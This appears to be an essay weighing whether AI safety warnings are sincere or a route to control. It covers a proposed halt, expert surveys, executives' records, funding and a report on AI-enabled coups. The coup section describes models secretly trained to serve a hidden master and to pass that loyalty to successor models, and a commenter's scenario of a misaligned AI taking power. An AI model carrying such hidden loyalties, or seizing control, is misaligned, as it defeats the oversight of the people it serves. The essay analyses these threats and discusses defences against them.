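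Few people would be under direct surveillance at first. Hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, and chatbot users would notice little except that their chatbots had stopped improving. Sutton's comparison of AI controls to controls on people therefore overstates what the chip rules would do to the general public. The comparison is more accurate for researchers, who could lose their field of work and then have officials track their careers.

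The table uses invented numbers to show how much the case for a halt depends on starting beliefs. It assumes that a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, and gives the highest chance of such a dictatorship, from any cause, at which a halt would still be worthwhile.

| Observer | Chance of extinction without a halt | Chance of dictatorship without a halt | Chance of extinction with a halt | Highest acceptable chance of dictatorship with a halt |
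|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears superintelligence | 10% | 10% | 3% | 24% |
| Doubts superintelligence | 0.1% | 2% | 0.03% | About 2.1% |

Both observers could be sincere, even though the first would accept more than double the original risk of dictatorship and the second would accept almost no increase. The second would be right to find MIRI's proposal reckless.

### Safety research on coups

Some safety researchers study concentrated power as a danger in its own right. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Its lead author, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, also studies how quickly AI might surpass humans (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025).

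People who want to stage a coup have always needed helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and anyone in the plot can expose it. If AI systems could do those jobs, the plotters would need far fewer willing people. The report describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that one person.
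- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to seem neutral while serving a hidden master. Armies and ministries adopt it, and because AI helps build later AI, the loyalty could pass to its successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading project have systems much better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anyone else's, and use them before others catch up.

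Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies aimed at both company leaders and governments. They say developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outside experts search models for hidden loyalties, disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. In their view, armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should command enough military AI to overthrow a government. They also advise governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

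This work identifies the chief executives of frontier developers as potential coup plotters and recommends rules that would make a takeover harder for them, which would be odd if safety research were a cover for gaining control. It is good evidence that the people who did the work don't have that motive, and some evidence that the colleagues who took it up don't either. It proves nothing about Altman or Amodei, because a movement can contain both people who fear concentrated power and people who want it.

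At least some AI safety advocates had this concern from the start, rather than adopting it recently to answer critics. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whom Merion West interviewed for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, says his worries about AI began with mass surveillance, manipulation, and companies and governments scripting people's lives. These worries are much like those of AI safety's critics.

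Some people who fear a coup still favor centralized control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build human-level AI might grow into a world government, and that a project led by a coalition of democracies, with temporary rules and fixed voting shares, is therefore preferable to a private one. Andreessen or Thiel would see this as what they warned about, but its proponents think it could prevent something worse, since they expect the power to exist whoever holds it.

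In the discussion under the report's online announcement, one commenter argues that people who used AI to seize a country would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with their plan and could not bring in many humans to watch it. If so, measures against coups would also help prevent a loss of control of AI, and the two groups of researchers have less to disagree about.

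### Whether the remedies conflict with a halt

Some of the report's remedies fit a halt easily, and others do not.

| Remedy against coups | Under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Easier, because inspectors can already see the code and data for larger training runs |
| Openness about computing power | Two governments would learn a great deal, but the public might learn little |
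| Several independent groups with advanced AI | Newcomers could not train equals to the best existing models |
| No single centralized project | No conflict during the halt, but a possible one afterward |

Sharing capabilities with several groups is a remedy for when somebody has very powerful AI. If a halt worked, nobody would have the systems that worry Davidson most, so there would be less to share. If it failed because one government cheated, rivals that had obeyed the rules would have nothing comparable. A halt would therefore make an AI-enabled coup less likely but might make one harder to resist, and good inspection matters for both reasons.

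Ending the halt is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including reliable methods of alignment and a "globally-monitored AI development project". By then the coalition would know where the chips were, employ many of the people who understood AI, and have long forbidden everyone else to proceed. If it allowed only one project, whoever ran that project would have the exclusive access that the report on coups warns about, and no competitors. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing before the halt began that several independent projects would restart together under the same inspectors. This would be less safe, because each extra project adds another chance of a fatal mistake, and anyone who thinks a single mistake would be catastrophic would find it hard to accept.

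## Do the people who warn believe what they say?

Unlike MIRI, the executives of AI companies have AI to sell, so their motives are harder to judge. Alexander thinks even their motives are easy to judge and calls the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the executives were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid. He isn't neutral, since he helped write the plan for a slowdown until 2040, but readers can check most of what he cites.

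### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence on outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues. He says the 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences and were mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

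Grace has explained her methods in detail for the previous round, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates to October 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered, or 15% of those the team contacted. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question. In the plainest, the team asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

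These answers vary with the wording of the question. Another version, which asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from about 38% to 51%. Alexander's "over half" for 2024 may therefore reflect a question's wording as much as growing alarm.

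Critics have also said that the survey overstates the fear, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Frightened researchers may have been more willing to answer. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median answer was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers.

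Even a strong response bias would leave many worried researchers. If people who would answer 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up half of the respondents but still a third of the field. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, a truly self-selected group, gave a much higher median answer of about 50% to a similar question.

Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for the result. But these respondents are also weaker authorities, because a researcher who has barely thought about a question is probably guessing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace says the answers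 refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the surveys are good enough to show that, but she doesn't offer the answers as reliable forecasts. The surveys are also strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear, though they can't show why a particular executive repeats it.

Hinton and Bengio know the field better than an average respondent and have thought about the danger for longer. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only since he left Google in 2023. Hinton told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. Alexander mistakenly attributes this regret to Bengio, who told the BBC that he felt "lost". In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that gets money from donors who share his worries. He had begun to warn the public two years earlier, so the money can't explain why he started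 warning.

If executives were inflating the danger for profit, their estimates should be higher than those of people with nothing to sell. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures that well-known people have given:

| Person | Position | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Works at MIRI | Over 95% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit | 46% |
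| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Founded xAI | 10–30% |
| Yann LeCun | Founded AMI Labs | Under 0.01% |

These people don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and they are not a random sample. But Amodei's estimate is close to Hinton's and Bengio's, and the highest estimates come from people outside the companies. So the executives don't seem to be exaggerating the fear. They could still be using it for profit, since they could do that by repeating a fear that others already share.

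### Before they had companies

People feared losing control of machines long before there was an AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, they had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts about superintelligence and its risks, and a short version came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. This history doesn't reveal anyone's motive today, because people can use an old fear as a pretext as easily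 as a new one.

Amodei's own record is more useful evidence of what he believes. On October 27, 2013, he met Yudkowsky and three others to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, so he had no stake in any AI company. Alexander cites the meeting's 62-page transcript as proof that Amodei was already discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity.

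In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei mostly argues that Yudkowsky has the problem wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, grows more powerful, and then fills the world with smiley faces. Amodei calls this "a very strangely written AI", because a system able to make people smile would need to understand them in detail. He suggests that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because of mistaken beliefs about it. He also thinks it plausible that people could build an AI that only answers questions, and that they could inspect its reasoning. But he agrees that an AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal, and that people should switch off one whose plans end with the destruction of the Earth.

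These are not "the exact same warnings" he gives now. Amodei took the subject seriously before he could profit from it, doubted the most alarming version, and became more worried as AI improved. An honest person's views might well develop that way. But his stake in AI grew over the same years, so we can't rule out from the timing alone that his interests influenced him.

The transcript also shows that some of these people were already thinking about control. Yudkowsky thought that civilization was failing to make AI safe and summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked whether to do the work in secret, because knowing how to build a safe AI would also help people build a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted a broad academic field instead. He noted that when people have agreed to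 hold back a dangerous technology, that has often involved "the government taking control of the technology". So the people in that room were discussing who should control AI out of fear, before there was much of an industry to capture.

By July 2017 Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 employees. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. But he considered this a "tail risk" and rejected MIRI's view that it was the likely outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as the technology got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down. He also wanted research that didn't exploit people's fear of AI rising up against its makers. Someone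 cultivating that fear for gain would be unlikely to have talked this way. He also said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI".

According to Alexander, Amodei told the same interviewer that he worried about a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. So his 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown continues an idea he held before he had a company or a lead to protect.

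Altman was running the incubator Y Combinator when he published his 2015 warning about superhuman AI. In the second part of the blog post, he asked governments to regulate it and wrote that ideal rules would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. He already had both this fear and the idea that the right people should build such AI first when he helped found OpenAI that December.

Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He had already invested in DeepMind, which he said he did to keep an eye on the technology. His conduct in 2023 is more suspicious. That March, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, he signed the open letter calling for a pause. He had been warning about AI for nine years, so he can't have invented the fear for xAI's sake, but a pause would have given xAI time to catch up.

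### What people gave up

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused, although according to Alexander this could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the condition that May, after the news site Vox reported it, and he kept the shares, but he had expected to lose them when he refused. A person who only pretended to fear AI would have had little reason to risk that much money for the right to talk about it.

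His refusal is strong evidence that he is sincere, but weak evidence about whether his former bosses are. The same goes for Hinton's departure from Google, Christiano's from OpenAI, and Coxon's from Anthropic. Others gave up less when they resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety team with him, left the same week and soon joined Anthropic. Both may be as sincere as Kokotajlo, but their moves are weaker evidence of it.

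The complaints of people who quit are more informative than the fact that they quit. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo and Coxon made similar complaints. These former insiders had grievances and would have been glad to expose a fraud, but they complained of recklessness and did not say that their colleagues were only pretending to be afraid. If the warnings were a scheme, very few people must have known about it.

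When the most frightened employees resign, those who stay are on average more comfortable with what the company is doing. Each departure therefore makes the sincerity of those who left weaker evidence that the company itself is sincere.

### Warnings, products and private emails

The obvious evidence against the founders' sincerity is that they built the technology they had warned could cause a catastrophe. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. People who share the founders' fear have made the same complaint. In *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by Akash, one commenter wrote that the AI safety community had created the race it feared, since the front-runners were all "AI Safety companies".

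This could be because the founders never believed the warning, or because they believed it but concluded that someone would build the technology anyway. Private messages can help show which, because they aren't written to impress legislators. Some of OpenAI's became public when Musk sued the company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

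In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over a for-profit company. Sutskever wrote to Musk, also on behalf of co-founder Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He added that Musk feared Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and that OpenAI shouldn't make it possible for Musk to become a dictator instead. Sutskever also questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive.

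These emails are bad for the pretext charge, because the founders feared in private what they warned of in public. They are also some of the best evidence that control mattered a great deal to them. Each of them seems to have thought that AI was too dangerous for one of the others to control. (Both sides in a lawsuit choose which emails to publicize, so the full correspondence might look different.)

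The founders were less candid about openness. They overstated how open they would be, and this is the clearest case of pretense in the emails. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched with a promise to collaborate freely, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He thought "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Amodei told Wiblin much the same about the name a year and a half later, so it wasn't a secret by then, but outsiders who took the name literally had reason to feel misled.

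Alexander also quotes a 2026 New Yorker article on OpenAI's early strategy. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed to executives that OpenAI avert an arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If the account is right, Amodei's side was pursuing cooperation in private, where doing so couldn't impress the public, while Brockman, a co-founder, was thinking about competitive advantage. A single motive therefore can't explain what the company did. But the account is one participant's memory of an old argument, and Alexander chose it to defend Amodei.

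Safety work could also pay. Amodei described to Wiblin a method for teaching an AI a goal that is too complicated to write down:

1. The AI tries something and shows a person two short video clips of its behavior.
2. The person picks the better one.
3. A second program learns from these choices to predict what the person wants.
4. The AI practices to please the second program, then shows the person new clips.

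Amodei and Christiano, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed a method for training AI with human feedback as safety research. With it, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about half an hour of one person's feedback. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that researchers who set out to prevent human extinction are in practice "building a product that people will pay for". That is evidence that they benefit from the work, but hardly that they are insincere, because a system that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell.

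Broken promises are more damaging. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Sutskever and Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team when the two men left ten months later. In April 2025 it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protections. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

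People who never believed in the danger would break such promises easily, but so might people who believe in it and think falling behind would be worse. The broken promises are therefore modest evidence of insincerity and much stronger evidence that commercial pressure changes what these companies do.

### Who pays for the fear

Campaigners and researchers outside the companies have interests too. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) traced the funding behind the 2023 open letters to Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement on extinction. It had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. In Washington, it was paying the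 salaries of technology fellows in the Senate and government departments.

The Future of Life Institute and Bengio dispute parts of this account. The institute told Brownell that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he belonged to neither group and did not consider himself an effective altruist.

The funding has effects that depend little on whether anyone is lying. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, thought it was influencing which topics junior academics chose. If so, part of the apparent agreement among younger researchers comes from one donor's priorities. Fellows in the Senate also bring attention to the donor's concerns, right or wrong, that other concerns may not get. This is influence over policy, and voters are entitled to know who pays for it.

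Some funders also have a commercial interest in AI. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so they stood to gain if the company did well. Their charitable money supported people who wanted rules that Anthropic could accept. But both had been funding work on the dangers of AI for years before Anthropic existed. Funders also look for people who already agree with them. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, for example, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, was convinced of the danger by books he began reading in 2015, and received two grants totaling $104,000 in 2022.

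### "Better us than them"

Even if everyone who warns is sincere, some of them will still seek power because they are afraid of who else might have it. Altman made this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, and Alexander (2026) develops it most fully in *Against SURA*. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They would then pause together for as long as their lead lasted, use very advanced AI to work on alignment, and release a superintelligence just before their less careful rivals caught up.

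Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has himself put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, finds this alarming. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026) compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. Buterin writes that Alexander's plan sounds wiser and kinder, but that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". As he sees it, both argue that AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first.

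The cases differ because Alexander's companies are supposed to use their lead to work on safety, and the entrepreneur made no such promise. But outsiders would have to trust the companies to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping, and the record of broken promises is not encouraging. Any company can also call itself careful.

People who reason this way want control because they believe the warning, which is the reverse of the charge that they warn in order to gain control. The two motives can look the same to a competitor or citizen who ends up without power. Sincerity may even make things worse, since someone who thinks extinction is at stake has less reason to compromise than someone who only wants money.

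Interests can also bias a sincere belief, as Goldman pointed out. People check unwelcome arguments for mistakes more carefully than welcome ones. Companies hire and promote people who accept the company's reasoning, and those who stop accepting it tend to leave. These pressures favor convenient beliefs, such as an AI executive's belief that AI is safest when their own company is in the lead. They do less to encourage the belief that AI could kill everyone, which is awkward for a company that sells AI.

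The evidence for these two beliefs also differs. Surveyed academics, Hinton, Bengio and many former employees share the fear. Far fewer outsiders share the conclusion that a particular company must lead, though Alexander, who has no AI company, accepts a version of it. That conclusion was already common at OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei told Wiblin that people there generally thought they had to be "at the forefront of AI" to work on its safety. It has since helped to justify a great deal of AI development.

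Some people in the field now say they were too slow to question the misuse of safety arguments. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments about making AI go well and were committed to "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". The essay also notes that the community seldom criticized AI companies until recently.

Alexander's third reason, that a plot of this kind would be dumb, doesn't help much here. A plan to gain power by frightening the government would have gone badly for Anthropic, whose models the government took off the market. But companies sometimes try foolish plans, and people's beliefs can drift toward their interests without any plan.

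### The same tests for the accusers

Sutton's accusation was more specific in 2023 than in his later speeches. He told Brownell that he had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He called the open letters a deliberate effort to change what the public considers reasonable. He said he had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and found no argument in them, only "people manipulating" and "using all the levers to generate fear".

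So he did once have three particular people in mind, none of whom ran an AI company. He accused them of manipulation but didn't say what they gained from it. He was right that the campaign was coordinated. The Future of Life Institute had emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, inviting him to "join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" in signing the other group's statement. But sincere campaigners also recruit famous people, so the coordination doesn't show that these campaigners were insincere.

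The accusers have fairly good outside support. Brena, who had no company to protect, signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and personal data, but he refused to sign the statement on extinction, which he found manipulative. Others had more to gain, such as Amir Hajian, an executive at a Toronto AI company. He told Brownell that strict safety rules looked like a way for the largest companies to build a moat and eliminate those without big money, "like us". He may be right, and he was open about his interest.

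Sutton and LeCun were already working for AI companies when they made their accusations in 2023, so neither can point to anything like Amodei's 2013 conversation, which took place before he had any job in AI. None of the accusers in the earlier cases gave up a job or a fortune to make their accusations. This shouldn't count much against them, since someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to leave an AI company over it.

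Their private messages would be more useful. OpenAI's founders look bad in places partly because a lawsuit exposed their emails. Executives at Meta and partners at Andreessen Horowitz might look no better if their messages to one another about AI safety, which remain mostly private, were also exposed.

Motivated reasoning affects accusers too, since it is convenient for an investor or a developer to believe that the danger is small. The surveys partly support the accusers. On the plainest question in 2023, at least half of the researchers gave a chance of 5% or less, so many people with no financial stake also think the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky claims. But the same researchers' answers are far above LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%, and a financial interest in Anthropic can't explain them.
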